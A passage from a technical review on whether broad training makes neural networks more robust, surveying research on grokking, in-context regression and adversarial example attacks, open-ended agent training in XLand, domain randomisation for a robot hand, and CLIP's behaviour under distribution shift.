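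Varma and colleagues used this account to predict an effect that nobody had reported. A network that has already learned the general procedure should return to memorising if it is trained further on a set smaller than the critical size. They trained networks on all the sums until the networks made no errors, then continued training on small subsets. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the other sums fell to nearly zero, which they called *ungrokking*. As they had also predicted, the strength of the weight decay made almost no difference to the result. The remaining examples were all correct and familiar, so narrowing the training data was enough to destroy the general procedure. A network that is robust to new inputs can therefore lose that robustness in later training.

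Near the critical size, the two kinds of circuit can coexist. Varma and colleagues ran 200 training runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, and at least six ended with middling accuracy on unseen sums, including one that settled at 83%. They acknowledge that their account is incomplete, because grokking can also happen without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce errors, has an effect similar to that of weight decay. They also expect the switch to be less clear-cut in realistic tasks, where many circuits of intermediate efficiency each contribute.

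Quintin Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposed that gradient descent favors general circuits because they receive more reinforcement. A circuit is reinforced each time an example it handles comes up, so one that stores a single answer is reinforced only by that example, and training on the others may degrade it. Pope suggested that shallow circuits therefore merge into more general ones, which merge again, until a single circuit carries out the whole operation.

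Pope measured generality by the number of training examples a circuit gets right. In Pope's illustration, one circuit that stores two answers is more general than two circuits that store one each, although neither would help with a third problem. So even if gradient descent prefers circuits that are general in this sense, the resulting network may not be able to handle inputs unlike its training data.

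Rohin Shah, who later co-authored the efficiency paper, had offered a different explanation. Shah thought gradient descent first finds a complicated memorising solution whose predictions never become fully confident, then drifts until it happens to reach the simpler general solution, whose predictions quickly do. Pope objected that in one of Power and colleagues' experiments, the improvement on unseen problems took about three quarters of the training run, which seemed too slow for a sudden discovery. Shah replied that progress is slow because a network that already gets nearly everything right receives only tiny corrections. Shah thought most networks probably do learn by merging shallow circuits. But most networks don't visibly grok, so Shah wanted an explanation specific to tasks where no intermediate solution between memorising and the true answer is useful.

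Shah also suggested a test. If the network only has to become more confident once grokking begins, much larger training steps should speed up grokking in proportion. Tom Lieberum tried this on modular addition, where steps ten times as large cut the grokking stage from about 1,700 steps to 150. But in Pope's runs, accuracy collapsed after the increase. The run with steps 50 times as large recovered and finished sooner than normal, but the run with steps ten times as large never became fully accurate on unseen problems. Larger steps never helped in Lieberum's experiment with permutations. Shah concluded that the results seemed to count against the sudden-discovery account.

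Nanda and colleagues' later findings don't completely fit either account. The circular procedure began to develop gradually well before accuracy jumped, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden discovery. But the memorised answers appeared to fade away as it developed, with no sign that they merged to form it.

Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues propose an idea close to Pope's in a more recent paper on language models, *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*. They propose that when different examples push a network's weights in the same direction, the network learns a shared solution that generalises. They report that this helps explain how circuits emerge in language models. Their proposal concerns how general solutions form, and it leaves open whether those solutions withstand perturbations.

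*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* argues that gradient descent tends to favour combinations of easily learned circuits over a simpler algorithm that is useful only once it is complete, because each training step is directed at immediate improvement. In one experiment, each image contained a handwritten digit and a pattern, either of which was enough to identify the correct label. The network learned to use both. When the researchers changed its weights to disable the pattern circuit, the network made more errors, but its loss was still only about a tenth of the disabled circuit's own loss.

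This suggests that a collection of shallow circuits can have an advantage over a single elegant procedure, because the circuits can back each other up. Suppose one circuit can classify 90% of images and guesses on the rest, and a second does the same for an independently chosen 90%. Together they have to guess on only 1% of images, and if one fails completely, the other can still classify 90%.

### Noise and attacks before and after the switch

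Tan and Huang (2023) make the most direct comparison in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*. They trained one network to add numbers modulo 113 and another to recognise handwritten digits. Throughout training, they measured how much each network's outputs changed when they added random noise to its training inputs. In both cases the change became smaller after the network had reached 100% accuracy on its training data, so the networks were less sensitive to noise once they had grokked than when they had only memorised.

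This is evidence for the weakest version of the hypothesis, the correlation. It doesn't show that the general procedure caused the stability, and Tan and Huang's own analysis suggests another cause. For a network that fits its training data exactly, they give this limit:

average sensitivity ≤ (‖W‖² / smallest ‖x‖²) × S

Sensitivity here is the squared rate at which outputs change with the inputs. ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights, ‖x‖² is the squared size of an input, and S is the sharpness, which measures how quickly the training error rises when the weights change. Both the weights and the sharpness decreased during training. Weight decay, which helps a network find the general solution, may also make it less sensitive to noise by shrinking the weights.

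Training for robustness can also help a network generalise. When Tan and Huang added noise to the inputs during training, the networks generalised sooner. The addition network trained without noise showed little sign of treating a + b and b + a alike until it grokked. The network trained with noise did so on the training sums as soon as it had learned them. Rewarding a network directly for giving the same output in both orders worked even better. Noise may make it harder for a network to rely on isolated memorised answers.

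Their noise measurement also has a limitation. It records whether the output stays the same, and the network already gets the training inputs right. A network could be very stable on those inputs and still give wrong answers to most unseen sums.

Robustness to deliberate attacks follows a different pattern. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) attacked networks repeatedly during training but never trained them on the attacked inputs. ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, began to resist the attacks only after about 10,000 training steps. By 200,000 steps, it was almost as accurate on attacked photographs as on normal ones. Humayun and colleagues call this *delayed robustness* and report it in other image classifiers, a small text model and a transformer trained on modular addition.

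For much of its training, then, the classifier could label new photographs well but still failed when someone altered them slightly. Longer training eventually made it more robust. Humayun and colleagues explain the delay by the network's geometry. A network of this kind divides the space of possible inputs into regions and applies a linear rule in each. Late in training, the borders between regions move away from the training examples and gather where the network changes from one label to another. Small changes to a training example then have a smooth, predictable effect on the output.

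The attacks on photographs used only ten steps of adjustment, so an attack with more steps might have succeeded more often. Most of the evidence also comes from image classifiers, which were accurate on new images but in which nobody had identified an algorithm. The evidence is therefore more about the effects of prolonged training than about the effects of learning a general algorithm.

### Learning a new task from examples

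A network can learn to work out new tasks from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. This is called *in-context learning*. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested how many training tasks a transformer needs before it can do this.

Each task had a hidden list of eight slopes, w. The network received up to 16 examples, each with eight input numbers, x, and an output, y. The output was the sum of each input multiplied by its slope, plus random noise. The network had to predict the output for a new x. Raventós and colleagues varied M, the number of different slope lists in training, and kept the total amount of training the same.

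They could compare the network with two ideal procedures. The first is best if the M training tasks are the only ones that exist. It takes an average of their slopes, weighted by how well each fits the examples:

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Here ŵ is the estimated list of slopes, Eᵢ is the total squared error that training task i makes on the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The second procedure is *ridge regression*, which is best if the slopes can be anything drawn from a bell curve:

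ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X contains the inputs of all the examples, y contains their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. When each example has a single input number, the formula is Σxy / (Σx² + σ²).

The two procedures can give very different estimates on a new task. Suppose there is one input, the only training slopes were 1 and 4, and σ² is 0.25, its value in the experiments. The new task has a slope of 2, and every example has x = 1 and y = 2. After one example, the first procedure estimates a slope of about 1.01, and further examples move the estimate closer to 1, the nearest training slope. Ridge regression estimates 1.6 after one example and 1.95 after ten.

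With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first procedure, excellent on the tasks it had trained on and poor on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The researchers found a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). Below the threshold, more training on the same tasks moved the network back towards the first procedure. Above it, more training brought the network closer to ridge regression, which made it nearly optimal on new tasks but less accurate on the training tasks than the first procedure would have been.

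The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, from about 2¹⁴ tasks for 8 inputs to 2¹⁶ for 32. Weight decay lowered it, as one might expect from the efficiency account, but also made performance worse. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and making that network deeper or wider raised it. So making these networks larger didn't by itself make them general, and could mean they needed more varied training first. Kirsch and colleagues had already seen in-context learning emerge with more varied training tasks, in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022). They used a simple classification problem, which Raventós and colleagues point out didn't allow the same comparison with ideal procedures.

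These results show that varied training can produce success at new tasks. But the new slopes came from the same bell curve as the training slopes, and the inputs had the same form, so the results cover new tasks but no other kind of change.

### Shifted inputs

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) changed more than the task in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* They trained a 12-layer transformer on noise-free problems with 20 inputs and compared it with *least squares*, the textbook method for finding the slopes that best fit the examples. Least squares is ridge regression without the σ² term, and it normally finds the exact answer when given 20 or more noise-free examples.

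On ordinary problems the network came close. Its error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero would score 1. Its errors after 40 examples under several changes were:

| Change | Network's error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 |
| Inputs vary in only 10 of the 20 dimensions | 0.00057 |
| New input has different signs from the examples | 0.004 |
| Slopes doubled | 0.0016 |
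| Slopes tripled | 0.0278 |
| Inputs halved | 0.013 |
| Inputs doubled | 0.043 |
| Inputs divided by three | 0.30 |
| Inputs tripled | 0.58 |

Least squares would have no error in any of these rows. The network did well when the examples and the new input came from different regions, where a method that relied only on the most similar example would have done badly. But tripling the inputs made the network's error nearly a thousand times as large. If x triples and the slope stays the same, y triples too, so the sum of xy and the sum of x² both become nine times as large, and their ratio, which is the least squares estimate of the slope, doesn't change. The network had learned a procedure that gives almost the same answers as least squares at the scale of its training data, but it hadn't learned that the scale is irrelevant.

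The network also shared least squares' sensitivity to noise. When Garg and colleagues added noise to the examples' outputs, the network's error was close to that of least squares for most numbers of examples, and both errors peaked when the number of examples was close to the number of inputs. Ridge regression would have had lower error, but the network was trained without noise, so nothing in its training favored that method.

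Breadth did help when the type of task changed. Garg and colleagues trained another transformer on functions computed by small neural networks, which are more complicated than straight-line relationships. It could also learn straight-line relationships from examples, although it had not trained on them. Its error on them was 0.05 after 50 examples and 0.01 after 100, still much higher than the specialist's error after 40.

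### Planted examples

An attacker can also change the examples themselves. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024), Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues studied attacks that alter a few of the 40 examples to force a particular wrong answer. They proved that changing a single example can make a simplified one-layer transformer give any answer the attacker wants. In that model, each example's contribution to the prediction is proportional to the example's output, so the attacker can calculate the output needed to produce the chosen answer.

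Least squares has the same problem. Suppose there are 40 examples, all with x = 1 and y = 1. Because every x is 1, least squares estimates the slope by averaging the outputs, which gives 1. If an attacker changes one output to 361, the estimate becomes 10. A method based on the median would still estimate 1.

The narrow procedure can be safer in this situation. If the only training slopes were 1 and 4, a procedure limited to those two slopes keeps its estimate near 1 until the planted output exceeds about 61. Beyond that, the estimate switches to 4, but no planted example can push it higher. Least squares can learn any slope from its examples, and the attacker exploits this. This compares ideal procedures, and a real network that had memorised its tasks might behave differently when it received an output of 361.

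Anwar and colleagues also attacked standard transformers, mostly with eight layers. Changing the inputs of one example usually brought the answer very close to the attacker's target, but an attacker who changed only outputs generally had to change several examples. Robustness did not consistently improve with depth in networks of 2 to 16 layers. Longer lists of examples helped if the attacker could change a fixed number of them, but not if the attacker could change a fixed proportion.

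The standard transformers and least squares were about equally easy to attack directly. Attacks designed for least squares affected some of the transformers in much the same way, but attacks designed for a transformer often had a very different effect on least squares. Anwar and colleagues infer that the transformers probably have weaknesses that least squares doesn't. The difference between the two also grew as the attacker's target moved further from the correct answer. So a transformer can agree with least squares on ordinary problems and still fail in different ways.

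A different general procedure might resist some attacks better. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) cites a 2021 result that regression is more vulnerable without a ridge term than with one when an attacker alters the new input. Both methods can learn any set of slopes, so they are about equally general despite differing in robustness.

In Anwar and colleagues' experiments, training against attacks affected robustness much more than depth did. Networks trained on prompts with three altered examples became considerably harder to hijack, even when the attacker altered seven. Adding this training after ordinary training worked about as well as using it from the start. Normal accuracy fell very slightly with training against attacks on the inputs and moderately with training against attacks on the outputs.

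## Do agents trained on open-ended tasks handle the unexpected better?

Small networks can become more general when their training tasks are more varied. *Open-ended training* applies this idea to agents on a much larger scale. The agent trains on tasks from a huge space, and the selection changes as it improves. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes how DeepMind did this with XLand, a space of simulated 3D games. Earlier game-playing agents had coped with new maps and opponents, but could fail catastrophically when the goal of the game changed. Stooke and colleagues wanted an agent that could play games it had never seen.

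### How XLand trains an agent

Each XLand task combines a world, a game and some co-players. A world is a walled landscape of tiles at different heights, with ramps between the levels. Players can carry the objects in it, which are cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. A nine-by-nine-tile world can have more than 10¹⁶ layouts. Each player has one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the other removes an object or a player for three seconds and returns it to its starting point.

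Each player in a game has a goal. Stooke and colleagues built the goals from simple relations, such as being near, on, seeing or holding something, and joined them with "and", "or" and "not". A goal might be to either hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one or keep an opponent in sight. In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the other, who tries to stay unseen. About 200 relations are enough for more than 10³⁷ two-player games. A game lasts two minutes, or 900 time steps, and a player gets a point for each step on which its goal is met. The agent receives a first-person image and its own goal, but it doesn't see the other players' goals or its own score.

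The co-players range from one that never moves to trained agents. Their behaviour can change what the agent needs to do. For example, if a co-player runs off with the purple sphere, the agent's best option may be to look for a yellow one instead.

Most tasks in such a large space are too hard or too easy for an agent to learn much from. Before a task enters training, the agent and a player that acts at random each try it ten times. The task is useful if the random player does badly and the agent usually beats it but rarely gets a high score. In the paper's example settings, the random player must average fewer than 5 points, and the agent must beat it by more than 2 points in all ten attempts and never exceed 450 of the 900 points. As the agent improves, some tasks become too easy and are dropped, and others become easy enough to learn from.

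The best settings for this filter also change during training. Stooke and colleagues therefore trained a population of agents together, each with its own settings, and regularly compared them on a separate set of tasks. In the later stages, one agent could replace another only if it did at least as well on its weak tasks and on its typical ones, and better on at least one of these measures. The replacement was a copy of the better agent with slightly altered settings.

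In *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), DeepMind repeated the whole process for five generations of agents. Each generation after the first learned partly by imitating the previous generation's best agent, which also joined the pool of co-players. To encourage exploration, the first two generations got points for achieving their goal, then for undoing it, then for achieving it again. Later generations trained on the real goals. Each agent in the final generation trained on 3.4 million different tasks, drawn from about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds.

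### Scores on new games

Stooke and colleagues' final test had 11,746 tasks, made by pairing 1,678 combinations of world and game with each of seven co-players. They kept these worlds and games, and any that closely resembled them, out of training. The final agent scored at least one point on 95% of the tasks, though it could earn a point by meeting its goal for just one step out of 900. The other tasks were impossible for people too, mostly because they required the agent to make an opponent hold something or stand on a particular floor.

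Because some games offer far more points than others, the researchers divided the agent's score on each game by the score of the best combination of trained agents they had for that game. If that combination gets 200 points and the agent gets 164, the agent's *normalised score* is 82%. A score of 100% means matching the combination, which may be far from perfect play. The final agent's 10th-percentile score was 82%, so it scored at least 82% on nine games in ten. Its median was 112%, so on half the games it beat the combination by 12% or more.

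The 10th percentile is more useful than the average for judging robustness, because the average can hide complete failure on a minority of games. Each game's score was also based on the co-players that were hardest for the agent.

Stooke and colleagues then removed parts of the training method to see which ones mattered. Without population training, the best agent's 10th-percentile score fell by about 20%. Replacing the part of the network that handles goals as well lowered the score by about another 30%. Removing the task filter lowered it by about 65%, though the paper's wording leaves it unclear whether the first two changes were still in place. If they were, and the losses multiply, the final score was only about a fifth of the original (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.35). The space of possible tasks was equally large throughout, so access to a vast range of tasks wasn't enough to make an agent general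 if it didn't also get tasks it was ready to learn from.

### Outside the training games

The test games still had a lot in common with the training games. For instance, training never included hide and seek, but it did include games in which one player had to see another. Stooke and colleagues therefore also hand-built tasks that would appear in training very rarely or never.

One experiment changed the agent's goal partway through a game, which had never happened in training. Across 500 simple tasks with an inactive co-player, the agent scored almost exactly as well as when the researchers erased its memory at the moment of the change. Its earlier goal didn't interfere with the new one. But the agent received the new goal directly, so it didn't have to work out that its goal had changed.

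Other findings come from individual episodes. In training, ramps always led to the upper floors. The researchers built a world without ramps and told the agent to get near a purple pyramid on a higher level. In the episode they describe, the agent looked around, then began throwing objects about. After about five seconds, a slab landed with one end on the upper floor. The agent froze it in place and walked up it to the pyramid.

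In another episode, the agent had to place a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one, but not near each other. It rearranged the cubes repeatedly and stopped after about 50 seconds, once the arrangement was correct. It had no access to its score, so it must have recognised success from what it saw. An analysis of 30,000 episodes supports this, since the researchers could usually tell from the agent's internal state whether its goal was currently met.

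These episodes show that the agent can solve such problems, but not how often it does. DeepMind published several different ways the agent reached the pyramid, so its success didn't depend on one lucky throw of the slab. DeepMind also said that such behaviour often looked accidental but occurred consistently. Throwing things around until something useful happens may be a good general strategy in XLand, where mistakes are usually harmless.

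It didn't help when the agent had to build more than one ramp. The agent also failed when a chasm lay between it and its target. It fell in and couldn't get out, although it could have built a ramp across. No training world had contained a place without an exit, so the agent had never needed to avoid one. Nayebi's results allow for this kind of failure, in which an agent performs very well in training but ignores a feature of the world that didn't matter there.

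Some of these failures could be corrected with a little more training. Stooke and colleagues trained the agent for another 100 million steps, about 30 minutes, on each of several hand-made tasks. This raised its average score from 39% to 77% of the maximum 900 points. A network trained from scratch for the same 30 minutes averaged 9% and scored nothing on most of the tasks. In one task, a co-player followed the agent, which had to lead it onto a particular floor. The agent never managed this at first, but did so consistently after the extra training.

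This is good evidence that broad training speeds up later learning. It is weaker evidence of robustness, because the agent practised the new task, which changed its weights, before the final measurement. The new network is also a weak baseline. A better one would be an agent trained for as long as the XLand agent, but on a single game.

A bigger limitation is how much XLand tasks have in common. Every player moves in the same way, sees through the same kind of camera and uses the same two gadgets. The objects have similar physical properties, and the landscapes use a small set of tiles. New co-players change how the world responds to the agent, but otherwise the tests mainly measure task generalisation. The agent could learn the physics of XLand once and rely on it in every game. We can't infer from its scores what would happen if objects became slippery or its controls were reversed.

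### When the rules change

DeepMind's next version of XLand varied some of the rules as well. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) introduced the Adaptive Agent, or AdA, which trained in worlds where objects could react with each other. For example, when a yellow sphere came near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube appear. A task could have several such rules, and the agent might see all, some or none of them. There were more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

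AdA gets several attempts at a task, each lasting between 10 and 40 seconds. It keeps its memory when the world resets after each attempt, so it can use what it discovered earlier. Its weights stay fixed, so this is in-context learning, with AdA's own experience in place of the worked examples that Garg and colleagues gave their transformers. AdA had up to six attempts at each task during training and up to 13 in tests.

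The researchers tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks and compared its scores with those of a version trained on the test tasks. With more attempts, AdA improved on over 80% of the tasks. In one hand-made task, some combinations of objects led to a dead end. AdA tried different combinations in its first attempts, then collected the objects more efficiently once it had found the right one. By the eighth attempt, it did nearly as well as the version trained on the tasks.

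On its first attempt at a task, AdA did as well as an agent trained with only one attempt per task, so learning to improve over repeated attempts didn't make its first attempt worse. Only the first score shows how well AdA copes with rules it doesn't know, since the later scores show how fast it recovers.

People also tried 30 hand-made tasks, and AdA improved about as quickly as they did. It couldn't do a few of the tasks that people could, including one that required using one object to move another, which hardly ever came up in training. AdA solved some tasks that people didn't, probably because those tasks needed precise control. The human players reported a delay in their controls, which may have lowered their scores.

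Larger versions of AdA did better. The researchers compared networks whose main part had between 6 million and 265 million weights. Size helped most when the agents had many attempts, and it helped more on the harder tasks than on typical ones. Longer memory had a similar effect. But the largest network wasn't always the best choice for a given amount of computing power.

The researchers also compared networks of the same size trained on pools of either 200 million or 25 billion tasks. Agents trained on the larger pool did better on new tasks, and the difference was greater for the larger of the two networks tested. The larger network seems to have fitted the smaller pool more closely than the smaller one did. Similarly, Raventós and colleagues found that larger transformers needed more training tasks before they learned a general method.

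This experiment comes close to varying only generality, but an agent trained on 200 million tasks is not narrow. The test tasks were also of the same kind as the training tasks, so the result shows that more variety in training helps with new tasks of that kind, but not whether it helps with a different kind of change.

Larger networks had less of an advantage when the worlds were simple. The researchers tested each agent on tasks as complex as its own training tasks, so they didn't find out whether an agent trained in complex worlds copes better with unfamiliar conditions in simple ones.

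### A narrow and a broad policy on the same robot

Neither of DeepMind's two projects tested a narrow agent under the same changes as the broad one. An earlier OpenAI project came close to doing so. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained policies entirely in simulation and then used them to control a real five-fingered hand. No simulation matches a real hand exactly, so every policy faced unfamiliar conditions on the robot.

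The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*, which varies the properties of the simulation during training. A policy trained with many levels of friction, for example, is more likely to handle the friction of a real hand. Researchers normally choose the range of each property themselves. Akkaya and colleagues instead used *automatic domain randomisation*, which starts with one simulated environment and widens the ranges as the policy improves.

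Suppose friction starts at 1.0. The algorithm regularly sets one property to the end of its current range and measures how well the policy does there. If the policy does well enough at the upper end, the range for friction might grow to 1.0–1.1, and later to 1.0–1.2. If the policy does badly there, the range shrinks again. The algorithm did this for many properties, including gravity, the size of the object, delays in the hand's movements and noise in its sensors. Akkaya and colleagues measured the overall breadth of training as:

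breadth = (1/d) × Σ log(widthᵢ)

Here d is the number of properties and widthᵢ is the width of the range for property i. An increase of 0.69 means the ranges are, on average, twice as wide.

They compared policies on a simpler task than the cube, which was to turn a block to one requested position after another. An attempt ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 positions. The table gives the average number of positions reached:

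| Training ranges | Breadth | In simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand, 13.8 days | −0.35 at most | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, after 0.6 days | −0.88 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, after 4.4 days | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, after 13.8 days | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, a larger and longer run | 0.31 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, another larger and longer run | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

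The comparison between the first and fourth rows is the closest this research comes to a fair test of the hypothesis. The two policies had the same design and training time, and differed only in their training environments. The broad policy's training ranges were at least 1.6 times as wide on average. In simulated conditions that matched the narrow policy's training, the narrow policy did slightly better, scoring 42.5 against 40.5. On the real hand, it kept 6% of its simulation performance, while the broad policy kept 33%.

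Each policy had only ten attempts on the real hand, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large. The other rows are harder to interpret, because the broader policies had also trained for longer. Both policies could only turn a block, so while the experiment shows the benefit of practising one task under many conditions, it doesn't show that learning many tasks would have the same benefit.

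The difference was even clearer between the networks that located the cube from camera images. A network trained without randomised images misjudged the cube's orientation by 4° in simulation and by 129° on real images, which is about as bad as guessing at random. With randomised images, the error was 6.5° in simulation and 7.8° in reality. The narrowly trained network did better in familiar conditions but failed outside them, a trade-off similar to that of the forest with firebreaks tuned to expected sparks.

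Wider training ranges may have helped only because they were more likely to include conditions like those of the real hand. But Akkaya and colleagues thought that a policy with memory, like theirs, learns to adjust to whatever hand it is controlling when there are too many training environments to memorise a solution for each. They report clear signs that their policy did this. Such a policy might also cope with conditions outside its training ranges.

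The cube itself was much harder. The best policy solved a partly scrambled cube in 60% of attempts and a fully scrambled one in 20%. OpenAI also disturbed the hand in ways that the simulation had never included, such as putting a rubber glove on it, tying two of its fingers together and prodding the cube with a toy giraffe. The hand could still make most of the necessary moves, though less well than usual. OpenAI didn't test a narrower policy under the same disturbances, so the block experiment is better evidence of whether breadth helps.

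This kind of robustness can also be short-lived. An earlier OpenAI policy averaged 18.8 positions on the real hand, but 4.0 when Akkaya and colleagues ran it again after changes to the hardware and the simulation.

### Environments that target weaknesses

Automatic domain randomisation widens the range of training environments wherever the agent is already doing well. Another approach, called *unsupervised environment design*, looks for environments where the agent does much worse than it could. Samvelyan (2024) develops several methods based on this idea in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*.

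These methods usually choose environments by regret, the difference between the best possible score and the agent's score. Regret is low in easy environments, where the agent already does well, and in impossible ones, where no agent could do better. High regret therefore indicates an environment that is difficult but solvable. The best possible score is unknown in most environments, so one method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent. If the second agent scores 0.9 in a maze and the first scores 0.2, the estimated regret is 0.7. A third network designs mazes to make this difference as large as possible.

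Samvelyan tried PAIRED on small levels from the dungeon game NetHack. The designer could place only four objects in a room five squares wide, choosing from walls, lava, monsters and locked doors. As training went on, the agent also improved on a larger two-room level that combined several of these dangers. It had never trained on a level of that size, though all the dangers were familiar.

In games with opponents, the hardest map depends on who the opponent is. An open map may be difficult against an aggressive player and easy against a cautious one. In an example from the thesis, choosing the map and the opponent separately by their average regret gives a pair with a regret of 0.4, while another pair has a regret of 0.6. Samvelyan's method, MAESTRO, therefore chooses the two together. It aims for the policy π that solves:

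minimise over π: the maximum over θ and c of [V(best policy) − V(π)]

Here θ is an environment, c is a co-player, and V is a policy's expected score against that co-player in that environment. Even in its worst case, the policy should score close to the best that was possible. Samvelyan proves a guarantee of this kind for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, but only if training reaches an equilibrium. The guarantee also covers only environments the generator can produce. An agent can have low regret on every generated level and still fall into a chasm if none of those levels contains one.

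MAESTRO's agents trained on random levels of a laser-tag game and random tracks in a racing game. Samvelyan then tested them on levels and tracks that people had designed, including copies of Formula 1 circuits. The agents beat those trained with other methods. On average, they also did better than specialists that had trained for just as long on only the level or circuit used in the test.

The generalists' win in the specialists' own environment is impressive, but only the generalists had to cope with unfamiliar surroundings. They may have won because they had become better players, or because the specialists were unused to opponents with a different style. To compare the two groups' robustness, Samvelyan would have had to move both groups to a new level and measure how much each one's performance dropped.

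Searching for high regret can also expose weaknesses in a trained agent. Samvelyan did this with TiZero, which had learned to play simulated football over 45 days and was the best system available at the time. The search places the players and the ball at random, and TiZero plays against itself from there. Then one of 51 other agents, mostly earlier versions of TiZero, takes over one side and plays from the same position. If the substitute scores where TiZero didn't, TiZero has missed a chance. For each substitute and each of 160 areas of the pitch, the search keeps the position where TiZero did worst compared with the substitute, moves the players and the ball slightly, and tries again.

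From random positions, TiZero did slightly better on average than the substitutes. But the search found weak points all over the pitch, and in about 90% of the positions it collected, a nominally weaker player did better than TiZero. Some of TiZero's mistakes were basic, such as passing to teammates who were clearly offside and sometimes scoring own goals.

So an agent can do well from random starting positions and still have many weaknesses that a search will find. TiZero played only football, so we can't tell from its failures whether a more general agent would have fewer. Researchers could test this in XLand with the same kind of search, looking for worlds where the final agent does worse than an earlier generation.

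### Practice in generated worlds

In XLand and NetHack, programmers decide in advance which objects and rules can appear. Newer agents can also practise in worlds that another AI model generates. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that carries out tasks in many virtual worlds and can improve by practising on its own. In one experiment, the agent practised in photorealistic worlds generated by the model Genie 3.

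The agent practised only in generated urban worlds, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. The researchers then tested it in natural landscapes, on tasks such as walking to a red mushroom. It did better on most of the natural tasks than it had before the practice. The researchers call this a first, preliminary example of an agent learning in generated worlds.

The change from cities to countryside is larger than the change from one XLand level to another, at least in appearance. But most of the tasks involved navigating to something, and the same model generated both kinds of world. The experiment also compared the agent only with an earlier version of itself. The agent may have improved because the urban worlds were varied, or just because it had more practice moving around. Comparing it with an agent that had the same amount of practice in a single city would show how much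 the variety contributed.

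## Do broad models cope better with changed conditions?

Researchers have studied changed conditions longest in image recognition, where a classifier's normal accuracy largely predicts its accuracy under a natural shift. Taori and colleagues found the closest fit on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as possible. Among the 78 classifiers with ordinary training, a line fitted to normal accuracy and ImageNetV2 accuracy accounted for nearly all the variation in the latter (r² = 1.00 after rounding). The fit was almost as close for ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects against random backgrounds and from unusual angles (r² = 0.95).

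In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern across more than 3,000 models. It held for satellite images taken years after the training images, and for animal photographs from cameras in new places. On small photographs, neural networks fell on the same line as much older methods, such as labelling each picture by its nearest matches in the training set. Making a model larger, training it for longer or giving it more of the same data moved it along the line but not off it.

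The line is straight only on a scale that stretches out scores near 0% and 100%:

Φ⁻¹(a₂) = m × Φ⁻¹(a₁) + b

As before, a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies under normal conditions and under the shift. Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a position on a bell curve, and the researchers fit m and b separately for each shift. With invented values of m = 1 and b = −0.3, a model with 80% accuracy should fall to about 71%, and one with 95% to about 91%. Under the same rule, the better model loses four points instead of nine.

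Most of these comparisons vary skill or size rather than breadth. Miller and colleagues came closer to testing breadth with models that had trained on ImageNet before specialising. On satellite images and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, these models followed the same line as models without the earlier training, so the earlier training gave them no extra robustness. On the animal photographs, they followed a different line.

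The pattern does not always hold. In one task, models had to find tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals, and researchers then tested them on slides from a new hospital. Among models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy training data and irrelevant features can reverse the trend, so that models with higher accuracy under normal conditions do worse when conditions change.

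### How CLIP left the line

Training on larger and more varied datasets had lifted some classifiers above the line, but usually by only a point or two. The amount of data didn't explain even these small gains. Taori and colleagues tested two models trained on the same 300 million Google images, and one scored 1.1 points above the line while the other scored 0.23 points below it.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI's CLIP, which learned to match images to texts by training on 400 million images from the web, each with its accompanying text. CLIP can pick the best label for a picture from any list a user supplies, with no further training, so it is much broader than a classifier with a fixed set of categories. Most ordinary classifiers lose about 12 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while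 the CLIP models lost about 6.

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, any of which could have made it more robust. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested these differences one at a time. To test the effect of language, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained some models on the photographs with this text and others on the same photographs with ordinary category labels. At a given accuracy on ImageNet, both kinds of model were about equally accurate under changed conditions, and much less accurate than CLIP.

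A second experiment removed most of the language from CLIP's kind of training. The researchers used about 15 million varied images from Flickr. One model learned from all the images and their captions, as CLIP does. The other first learned from the images alone, and then from simple category labels for about 11% of them. Their results were almost the same:

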